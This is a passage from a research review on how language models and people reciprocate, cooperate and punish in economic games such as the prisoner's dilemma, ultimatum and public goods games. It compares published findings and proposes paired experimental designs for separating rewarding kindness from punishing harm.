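When Pal and colleagues had their five models play one another for exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and no model defected earlier. Affonso found larger differences between models when they faced a wider range of partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6% of ninth rounds and 56.9% of tenth rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% to 0% and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

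Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 can't have been pure copiers, since some of their partners had cooperated in round nine. Intrinsic reciprocity doesn't explain their sudden drop in cooperation either. Both models have high scores on Affonso's reciprocity index (74.7 and 70.7 points), but they had apparently been cooperating for the sake of later rounds. Claude's rate stayed steady, so much of its cooperation must have another explanation. Telling whether that is reciprocity or altruism would require splitting its tenth-round choices by what the partner did in round nine.

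### What a model writes before it exploits a cooperator

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives experimenters another way to look for motives. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They had it play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In the prompt, they told the model that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another and asked it to choose the action that best served its long-run interest.

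The team cut off each piece of reasoning after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of partner it faced and one about its next move. They recorded the probability of each answer.

Against the partner that always cooperated, the results were:

| Rounds | Probability given to "always cooperates" | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
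| 11–20 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 21–30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The model defected more as it became sure that its partner would cooperate regardless of what the model did. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. An agent that copied its partner's last move would have kept cooperating, and so would one that reciprocated. Within each round, the answer about the partner usually settled well before the answer about the move. This suggests that the first influenced the second, though the timing alone can't prove it.

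Tit-for-tat punishes defection, so the model would have earned more by cooperating with it. The model tended to cooperate when it correctly identified tit-for-tat, but it failed to identify it in almost half of the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook the partner for one that always defects, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning.

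This is a single small model that was prompted to be self-interested, but its behaviour shows why an agent's four probabilities may depend on its partner. After the same round of mutual cooperation, this model might cooperate with a partner it took for tit-for-tat and defect against one it took for an unconditional cooperator. Its value of p_CC would then depend on which partners the experimenter had chosen. Reporting the four probabilities separately for each partner would reveal this. The partners should include one that always cooperates, because an agent would keep cooperating with it only out of intrinsic reciprocity, altruism or habit.

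## Rewarding kindness and punishing harm as two separate measures

A partner in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so most indices of reciprocity subtract an agent's response to unkind acts from its response to kind ones. Two agents can get the same result for opposite reasons. Suppose an agent can spend points to raise or lower its partner's payoff. In this table, points spent on helping are positive and points spent on harming are negative:

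| Agent | After a kind act | After a neutral act | After an unkind act | Kind minus unkind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarder | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Retaliator | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

The rewarder repays every favour and never retaliates, while the retaliator punishes every harm and never repays a favour. A partner could exploit the rewarder without consequence but could never earn the retaliator's help. A company choosing an agent to negotiate for it would want to know which of the two it was getting, and it couldn't tell from a score of 6.

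Many theories assume that a player who rewards kindness also punishes harm. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, a single parameter, Y, controls both, so a player with a Y of 0 neither rewards nor punishes. Charness and Rabin's formula is an exception because it has a term for misbehaviour but none for kindness.

### The evidence from people

People seem to react more strongly to intended harm than to intended help. *Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps* (Offerman, 2002) compared intentional helpful and hurtful choices with unintentional ones. Participants were 67% more likely to answer a hurtful choice in kind when it was intentional, but only 25% more likely to return a helpful one. Offerman suggests that the difference comes from a self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for good outcomes and blame others for bad ones.

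Al-Ubaydli and Lee (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity*, got largely the same result after also measuring what players thought others expected of them. But when nobody had created an inequality on purpose, people were more likely to reduce it by raising a payoff than by lowering one.

The people who punish most might also reward most, even if one disposition is stronger than the other. Testing this requires measuring both in the same people. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2006), in *Success and Prevalence of Homo Reciprocans*, used a German household survey in which 20,774 people rated six statements from 1 to 7, three about returning favours and three about taking revenge. The correlation between people's average ratings on the two sets was 0.024. The sample is large enough to distinguish this from zero, but either average explains less than 0.1% of the variation in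 the other.

People who scored high on positive reciprocity worked longer hours, had more close friends and were more satisfied with life. Those who scored high on negative reciprocity had fewer close friends, took more sick days and were more likely to be unemployed. The published version, *Homo Reciprocans* (2009), again links positive reciprocity to higher wages and harder work. A survey can't establish whether the trait or the outcome came first, and people may admit to gratitude more readily than to vengefulness. Survey answers about reciprocity also poorly predicted choices with money at stake in the experiment by Fallucchi, Leina and Quercia.

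However, experiments with actual choices support the same conclusion. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, had people play ultimatum, dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games. Rejecting unfair offers did not predict prosocial behaviour in the other games, such as returning money in the trust game. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* examined how 12 economic measures vary together and found two clusters, one for cooperation, which included trust-game returns, and one for punishment, which included ultimatum rejections. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, which used data from several countries, also found no overall correlation between prosocial behaviour and punishment.

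### What an ultimatum rejection measures

These correlations may be weak partly because people reject offers for different reasons. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, tested 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs and combined their choices in seven other games into a standardised score for prosocial behaviour, with an average of zero. The 263 people who rejected at least one unfair offer scored 0.04 on average, and the 190 who rejected none scored −0.03, a difference that was not statistically significant.

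But the rejecters fell into two groups. The 144 who also paid to punish someone for treating a stranger unfairly scored 0.35, while the other 119 scored −0.33. Yamagishi and colleagues call the second group spiteful and argue that its members reject low offers to avoid being placed beneath the proposer. The link between altruism and rejection is also unclear. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that extraordinarily altruistic adults rejected unfair offers no more often than a comparison group, but that self-rated altruism did predict rejection.

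Most rejections depend on their effect on the proposer. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses the money but the proposer keeps theirs. People rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. This counts against the idea that rejection is mainly a way to express anger, but it fits negative reciprocity, spite and inequality aversion equally well.

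Researchers also cannot compare ultimatum rejections directly with trust-game returns, because changing the other player's payoff costs a different amount in each game. A responder who rejects 10 dollars out of 100 removes 9 dollars from the proposer for each dollar given up. In the trust game, each dollar returned adds only one dollar to the sender's payoff. An agent could therefore look vengeful simply because taking a dollar from the other player costs one-ninth as much as giving them one.

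### Three acts at one price

A paired design measures both dispositions in the same agent at the same price. Suppose the agent and its partner start with 50 points each. The partner can give the agent 10 points, do nothing, or take 10 points from it. The agent can then spend up to 10 points on its partner, and each point either adds 3 to the partner's total or removes 3. The experimenter writes one of the partner's three acts into each prompt, using a fresh conversation every time, and calculates:

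response = points spent on helping − points spent on harming

positive reciprocity = response after a gift − response after nothing

negative reciprocity = response after nothing − response after a theft

The two scores add up to the single score in the opening table, so separating them loses no information. The rewarder gets 6 for rewarding kindness and 0 for punishing harm, and the retaliator gets 0 and 6.

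Using the response to a neutral act as the baseline makes a big difference when an agent is generous by default. Suppose a third agent spends 4 points on helping after a gift, 4 on helping after nothing, and 2 on harming after a theft. A researcher who measured from zero would report 4 points of reward and 2 of punishment. Measured from its response to the neutral act, the agent's positive reciprocity is 0, because it helps just as much without a gift, and its negative reciprocity is 6, because after a theft it withholds the usual 4 points of help and spends 2 on harm.

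Whether doing nothing is neutral depends on what else the partner could have done. Suppose the partner can give, do nothing or steal, leaving the agent with 60, 50 or 40 points. Under Rabin's measure of kindness, the fair payoff is then 50, so a gift has a kindness of 0.5, doing nothing 0 and a theft −0.5. If the partner can't steal, the fair payoff rises to 55 and doing nothing has a kindness of −0.5, the same as theft had before. The measure of positive reciprocity then includes the agent's reaction to being slighted. The prompts should therefore list the same three options every time. To check how the agent sees them, the experimenter can ask it in separate conversations to rate the kindness of each act, as Falk and Fischbacher did with their students.

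*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) tested something close to the punishment half of this design on 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. In most of its six games, a partner either stole 20 pence from the participant or did nothing, and the participant could pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the partner's money. In one version, a computer decided whether the theft happened. Participants punished thieves more, but they also often punished partners who had done nothing, so not all punishment after a theft is a response to the theft.

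Only 39 of the 2,010 people (2%) behaved as pure negative reciprocators, who punished every deliberate theft from themselves, spared the partner when the computer had decided, and never punished anyone for doing nothing. Another 265 (13%) punished only thefts that left the thief richer than the victim, which suggests a concern with inequality. About 43% never punished at all, and 41% fitted none of the patterns that Claessens and colleagues defined.

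Inequality can also distort the paired design, because helping and harming change the gap between players by different amounts even when their prices are equal. An agent that is ahead narrows the gap by 4 points for each point it spends on helping, while an agent that is behind narrows it by only 2 for each point it spends on harming. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, helping is worthwhile if β, the weight on guilt, is above 0.25, but harming is worthwhile only if α, the weight on envy, is above 0.5.

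Lu and colleagues estimated a β of 0.61 and an α of 0.04 for GPT-4o, which lie on opposite sides of these thresholds. An agent with those weights and no reciprocity would spend 5 points after a gift, leaving both players with 55, and nothing after the other two acts. It would score 5 for positive reciprocity and 0 for negative reciprocity, the same as a grateful agent that never retaliates.

To correct for this, the experimenter can repeat all three treatments with a random draw in place of the partner's choice, then subtract the new scores from the original ones. The inequality-averse agent would spend the same amounts again, so both of its corrected scores would be zero.

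When comparing many models, using the same neutral responses for both scores makes the two dispositions look more opposed than they are. If chance raises a model's neutral average, its positive reciprocity score falls and its negative reciprocity score rises by the same amount. Collecting a separate neutral sample for each score avoids this problem.

### Withholding help and paying to harm

The generous agent's negative reciprocity of 6 has two parts. After a theft, it stops spending 4 points on helping, which saves it money, and starts spending 2 points on harming, which costs it money. Both changes leave the partner worse off, but only the second shows that the agent will pay to retaliate. Researchers should therefore report helping and harming separately as well as the net response.

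In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent that answers defection with defection earns 1 point instead of 0. A low rate of cooperation after defection therefore shows at most that the agent withholds help, and a purely selfish agent would also have a low rate. In *Reciprocity*, Guala describes a related distinction between weak reciprocity, which relies on long-term benefits and on ways to deter free riders that require little sacrifice, and strong reciprocity, in which people punish at a loss to themselves even in one-shot games.

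In people, the willingness to help can be unrelated to the willingness to pay to punish harm. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, classified people by their contribution schedules and then had them play a single public goods game with punishment. Free riders spent about as much on punishing low contributors as conditional cooperators did. In the first experiment, 46 people met someone who had contributed less than they had, and 57% of the free riders and 44% of the conditional cooperators among them punished. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a second experiment with 272 people supported the conclusion that the two types punish alike. An agent that never rewards generosity may therefore still pay to punish.

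### Giving and punishing in language models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) measured giving and punishing in the same models, and how reasoning changes each. They first had GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game in which each of four players either contributed 100 points or kept them. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, and 33% of the time when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%.

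These instructions may have influenced the model's answers in ways besides giving it time to think. In one example, the model wrote a list of steps that ended with ensuring its self-interest, an aim that isn't in the game's rules. The reflection prompt's request to consider the outcomes may have implied that the model's first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, only one model was built or set to reason before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. In the dictator game, each model divided 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either kept 100 points or gave them to the other player, who received double. The arrows run from the model without reasoning to the one with it.

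| Models | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Giving fell in every comparison. But each of the first three pairs consists of two different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude pair is the same model with a setting off and on, so it best isolates the effect of reasoning. Its cooperation hardly fell in the last two games.

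The punishment games gave less consistent results. As the responder in the ultimatum game, each model named the lowest offer out of 100 that it would accept. In second-party punishment, the prompt stated that the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In third-party punishment, one player had taken points from another, and the model was an observer. In the last two games, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

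| Models | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished its own partner | Punished as a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |

Reasoning made all four pairs less likely to punish their own partner. But when DeepSeek and Claude reasoned, they demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game and punished more as third parties. If a single disposition produced both giving and punishing, reasoning should have moved them in the same direction.

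A single score would also hide differences among the models without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemmas but punished its own partner only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated 3% of the time and punished 90% of the time, a pattern similar to that of the free riders in Weber and colleagues' experiment.

None of this measures positive reciprocity, because nobody had been kind to the model before it chose whether to give. The punishment games do follow an unkind act, but they have no neutral treatment, so an agent that would punish anyone scores the same as one that retaliates. In second-party punishment, the partner also ended up with 200 points to the model's 50, so inequality aversion could explain the punishment. The prompt described future interaction as uncertain, so deterrence is another possible motive.

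The unkind acts weren't equal either. GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who had failed to give, but almost always punished a player who had taken. Li and Shirado's design can't show whether GPT-4o gave more weight to others than to itself or treated taking as worse than not giving. A paired design with equal acts could distinguish these explanations.

In another experiment, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. GPT-4o cooperated less when it had more o1 partners, and o1 cooperated more when it had GPT-4o partners, so both models adapted to their group. In groups with two of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

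### Acceptance thresholds

Ultimatum thresholds are useful in practice because people may delegate bargaining to an agent that can refuse a poor deal. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about norms for such agents. Respondents considered it no less appropriate for a language model acting on someone's behalf to reject an offer than for a person to do so.

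An inequality-averse responder's threshold follows directly from its envy. Accepting m out of 100 leaves the responder 100 − 2m behind, so it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting when

α = m / (100 − 2m)

Li and Shirado's average thresholds of 7, 10 and 22 therefore correspond to α values of about 0.08, 0.13 and 0.39. The calculation shows that envy could produce these thresholds without any reciprocity, but not that the models are envious.

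Published thresholds for GPT-4o vary a good deal. Li and Shirado found an average of 10, while the version tested by Wang, Yao and colleagues would accept 1 in every run. Lu and colleagues' estimate of α implies a threshold of about 4, though their game offered only an equal or an unequal split and so didn't measure a threshold directly. Li and Shirado's average can also mislead, because GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 12 and so must have included some much higher thresholds along with many low ones. DeepSeek-R1's thresholds were higher and far more consistent, with an average of 22 and a standard deviation of 3.

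Stating a threshold also means deciding in advance, and people punish less when they do that than when they face a real offer. Presenting fixed offers one at a time, as Bin Tareaf did, would show whether a model acts on the threshold it states. Repeating those offers with a random draw in place of a proposer would show how much of the threshold depends on someone having chosen to be unfair.

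## Costly punishment by group members and by third parties

In a two-player game, an agent can respond to a defection by withholding help. But in a public goods game, an agent that gives less to hurt one free rider also lowers the earnings of everyone who contributed. Experimenters therefore add a punishment stage, in which players can take money from particular members of their group.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used the now-standard version. After each round of the 20-token game, all four members see what the others contributed and can assign each of them 0 to 10 deduction points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. Everyone decides at the same time, and nobody learns who punished them.

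Suppose three members each give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider earns 12 tokens more than if they had also given 20. Four deduction points cancel that gain, but a selfish contributor would rather let the other two pay for them. In the last round, a selfish player has no reason to punish, because the target has no later round in which to behave better, yet people still punish. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that several studies have drawn attention to last-round punishment for this reason, and that a similar argument applies to groups of strangers who never meet again.

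In early experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), people punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. In their better-known 2002 experiment, whose design Herrmann and colleagues adapted, cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter called the punishment altruistic, because punishers paid for it and gained nothing material, and they attributed it to anger at defectors. These findings look like negative reciprocity, but results from a wider range of places make that interpretation harder to maintain.

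### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without. The table gives the average contribution in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
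| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. How harshly people punished free riders varied little between cities, but antisocial punishment, which means paying to punish someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more, varied much more. Boston had hardly any. In some other cities, people punished those who gave as much as they did or more just as harshly as those who gave less. Across the cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90.

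Punishing a member who gave more than the punisher can't be a reply to an unkind contribution. Suppose an agent gives 5 tokens and another member gives 15. The other member's contribution has earned the agent 6 tokens, while the agent's has earned the other member only 2. A reciprocal agent should be grateful, or at worst indifferent. Envy doesn't explain the punishment either, because the member who gave more has earned less.

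A taste for winning does explain it. In Charness and Rabin's formula, a player puts a weight w on the other player's payoff and 1 − w on its own. Spending one point therefore changes the punisher's utility by

−3w − (1 − w) = −1 − 2w

which is positive if w is below −0.5. Such a player punishes everybody, whatever they contributed. Herrmann and colleagues mention this motive along with several others, such as resentment of do-gooders, a wish to make everyone conform, and an attempt to get even more out of people who already give a lot.

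But they consider revenge the most likely motive in most cities. Revenge is a form of negative reciprocity, though it is a response to punishment and not to contributions. A free rider whom the group punished in round three may retaliate in round four against the high contributors, who probably did the punishing. In the data as a whole, people punished antisocially more after receiving more punishment in the previous round, even after the team controlled for contributions. The effect was clear within seven of the 16 cities. The experimenter can exclude this motive only in the first round, before anyone has punished anyone.

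If two members both give nothing and one punishes the other, this counts as antisocial punishment under the definition, even though the target has been as unkind as the game allows. Punishment of members who gave the same as the punisher is therefore worth reporting separately from punishment of members who gave more.

### Three measures of who gets punished

Researchers who want to know what an agent punishes usually calculate one or more of three numbers.

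The targeting slope is the coefficient from a regression of the punishment each member receives on that member's contribution, and it is negative if low contributors are punished more. The antisocial share is the fraction of all deduction points that go to members who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Four hypothetical punishers, each of whom contributed 10 tokens, show how the two measures differ. The middle columns give the points each punisher assigns to targets who contributed 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens.

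| Punisher | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Slope | Antisocial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes low contributors | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0% |
| Punishes everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 60% |
| Punishes anyone who differs | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Punishes high contributors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 | 100% |

A slope of zero fits the competitive player, the conformist, and an agent that never punishes. The antisocial share, which is the share of punishment aimed at people who gave at least as much as the punisher, distinguishes them slightly better, but it needs a baseline. An agent that contributes nothing has an antisocial share of 100% whomever it punishes, because everyone else gave at least as much. In Herrmann and colleagues' regressions, about 70% of the observations paired a punisher with someone who had given at least as much, so a player who chose targets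 at random in those groups would have had a share of around 70%.

The third number, the correlation between the punishment a player receives in one round and the punishment it sends in the next, is meant to measure revenge. But it can be positive even when nobody is taking revenge if some groups are harsher than others, because members of harsher groups both receive and send more points in every round. With an AI agent, the experimenter can avoid this problem by making up the previous round, as Pal and colleagues did for the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter would tell the agent in some prompts that it lost nothing to punishment and in others that it lost 9 tokens, and would keep everything else the same. The data from the 16 cities are public, so researchers can also calculate the same numbers for people.

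### Small models that punished contributors

Teo added Herrmann and colleagues' punishment stage to his experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. These results are for the instruction-tuned models with neutral wording. The last two columns give average contributions in the final round.

| Parameters (billions) | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Revenge correlation | Without punishment | With punishment |
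|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

At three of the six sizes, the models punished high contributors more than low ones. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more, as people in Boston do. The punishment stage did not raise contributions at any size, whereas Teo, drawing on the 2002 and 2008 experiments, puts the gain for people at about 12 tokens in the final round, from 3.0 to 15.2.

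Teo concludes that the antisocial models punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, starting in the first round, and not in revenge. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models fit that description, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors only later.

The near-zero revenge correlations are weak evidence that the models don't retaliate. The punishment prompt in the paper's appendix lists everyone's contributions in the current round, gives the prices, and asks for the points, but it doesn't tell the model whether anyone punished it in the previous round. Punishment may have failed to increase cooperation for a similar reason. The histories printed for the contribution decision list contributions and earnings. If the games with punishment used the same format, a model could have noticed punishment only as an unexplained drop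 in its earnings.

A weak model might also produce positive slopes by mistaking the punishment question for a request for a score. The prompt shows a line such as "Member A: put 14 in the pot" and then asks for a number from 0 to 10 for Member A, so the model might write bigger numbers next to bigger contributions. If it wrote half of each contribution, every punisher would add 0.5 to the slope, and three punishers would add 1.5. This is close to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's first-round slope of 1.41. The explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by having the prompt state how many tokens each member kept instead of how many they contributed. A model that follows the size of the number would then switch to punishing free riders, while a model that already punishes free riders would continue to do so.

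When Teo's program couldn't find a number in a model's answer, it recorded a zero, so the models punished at least as much as recorded. Teo argues that this hardly affects the slopes. If the failures were random, the slopes would keep their direction but become shallower. For example, with 30% of answers lost, a true slope of −0.30 would appear as −0.21. If the failures were more common in some kinds of group than in others, the zeros could bias the slope in either direction.

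Teo also tried calling the points "fees", just "points", or "punishment", while keeping their effects the same. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment", but no word consistently produced the highest contributions across model sizes. The slopes also varied considerably with the wording, and Teo treats the targeting result as something for others to replicate.

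### Choosing a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* let agents choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each agent chose its group at the start of every round. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among that group's members. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

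The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, in which people were wary of the sanctioning group at first but moved into it over time. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
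| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The paper's main claim is that reasoning models (the last five rows) become free riders. This is true of o1-mini and o1-preview, but the o3-mini results fit the claim less well. Its average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, and no agents free-rode at medium effort. The high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview results come from a single run each, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before.

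The ratio of punishments to rewards is the more relevant column for reciprocity. People punished more than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished. The researchers wonder whether the models understand deterrence, but groups made up of GPT-4o, Llama or DeepSeek-V3 had no free riders to punish (last column), so even an agent eager to retaliate would have had little occasion to. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o, at least, does punish when a prompt describes an offender.

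Punishing also reduces the group's total by 4 tokens, whereas rewarding only moves a token from one member to another. An agent that cares about the total would therefore have a reason to prefer rewards even if it were willing to retaliate. The ratio also leaves out how much an agent spent and on whom. At medium effort, o3-mini punished fairly often relative to its rewards in groups with no free riders, so it must have punished agents that had contributed more than a quarter of their tokens.

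The experimenter could fix this by making one of the seven agents a script that contributes nothing from, say, the fifth round on, and counting how many punishment points the others assign to it before and after that round. A second script that always contributes everything would reveal any antisocial punishment.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

A group member who punishes a free rider has lost money because of the free riding, so the punishment could be retaliation for that loss or enforcement of a rule that people should contribute. In third-party punishment, someone pays to punish an act that did not affect them. They have no loss to retaliate for, which leaves enforcement of the rule as the explanation.

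Fehr and Urs Fischbacher introduced the standard design for studying third-party punishment in 2004. An observer with their own money watches two others play a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma, and can then pay to reduce a player's earnings. A selfish observer would never do this, but Carpenter and Matthews report that a substantial number of observers punished unfair divisions and defections, even though each game was played only once.

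Whether third-party punishment counts as reciprocity depends on the definition. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, include it because they define strong reciprocity as a tendency to cooperate when treated fairly and to punish those who don't cooperate. This report uses a narrower definition, a response to how the partner treated the agent. Third-party punishment is then only indirect evidence of reciprocity, because the observer is responding to how someone else was treated. An agent that pays to punish a wrong done to a stranger will probably also punish a wrong done to itself, but in Li and Shirado's games GPT-4o mostly punished only wrongs done to strangers.

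Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran the largest comparison of models and people. In each of 60 trials, one player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points could either accept the division or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The price ranged from 0 to 9 points, and the trials covered every combination of the six divisions and ten prices. Observers also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, after seeing the division and again after deciding.

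The study had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults in its main part and 4,068 AI agents. Four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) each played once for every human participant, under a persona with that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological tests. Because all the agents came from these four models, the sample size for claims about language models in general is closer to four than to 4,068.

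All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division grew more unfair and less as the price rose. The models began punishing often once the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and greater unfairness beyond that made little difference. Price also affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

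The jump in punishment between an equal split and a 16–14 split helps to rule out envy. The observer has only 10 points, so the divider is 5 points ahead after the equal split and 6 ahead after the unequal one. An observer who minded being behind would mind both about equally. The models must have been reacting to the unfairness between the other two players, or to the word problem's resemblance to many others that treat unequal splits as wrong. Since a punishment always took everything the divider had, the design can't show whether the models would have punished more unfair splits more severely.

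### Feelings as a reason to punish

Liu and colleagues focused mainly on the ratings. They trained a program to predict each decision from the division, the price and the two ratings of feeling, and estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions. For people, price accounted for 31% and the pleasantness rating for 21%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the pleasantness rating contributed most, at 43% and 41%, and price contributed less than it did for people. High prices weakened the link between feeling and punishment in people but strengthened it in these two reasoning models.

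A model that gives a rating of "−80" and then chooses "punish" may have produced both from the same reading of the situation, so the team also ran the task without the ratings. The agents and a group of 76 people punished less in that version. Asking for ratings increased punishment more in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. In a further comparison with people, entering answers to arithmetic problems on the same kind of grid didn't increase punishment.

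Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that models use something like emotion to decide. There is good evidence that the question changed the decisions, but what the change means is less clear, because a model's own rating becomes part of the text it continues from. A model that has written that it feels terrible about a division would be inconsistent if it then let the division stand. An experimenter who only wants to measure how much an agent punishes should leave such questions out or ask them in a separate conversation.

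### When nobody is watching

An observer may also punish to look good. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested this with agents built on GPT-4o. Each agent saw a player with 10 dollars share none of it, and could pay 2 dollars to take 6 from that player. The agent would then play a trust game with a new partner. In the public version, the agent read in its prompt that the new partner would hear about its decision, and in the private version that the decision would stay secret.

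The agents punished 64.8% of the time in public and 48.9% in private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and the rest to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. On that reading, reputation accounts for about a quarter of the public punishment. But the rates depend heavily on how they built the agents. Without personas, which gave the agents invented backgrounds and personalities, GPT-4o punished every time, so the 48.9% mostly reflects the mixture of personas. The 16-point drop is the more useful result because both versions used the same method.

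In the trust game that followed, agents that had punished returned 55% of what they received and the others returned 45%. The gap was similar among people in the 2016 experiment that Cross and colleagues were replicating, where punishers returned 45% and the others 37%. The agents' result doesn't require a link between third-party punishment and positive reciprocity in GPT-4o itself, because each agent made both decisions under the same persona. An agent playing a character described as fair-minded will both punish meanness and share money.

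### The victim and the observer

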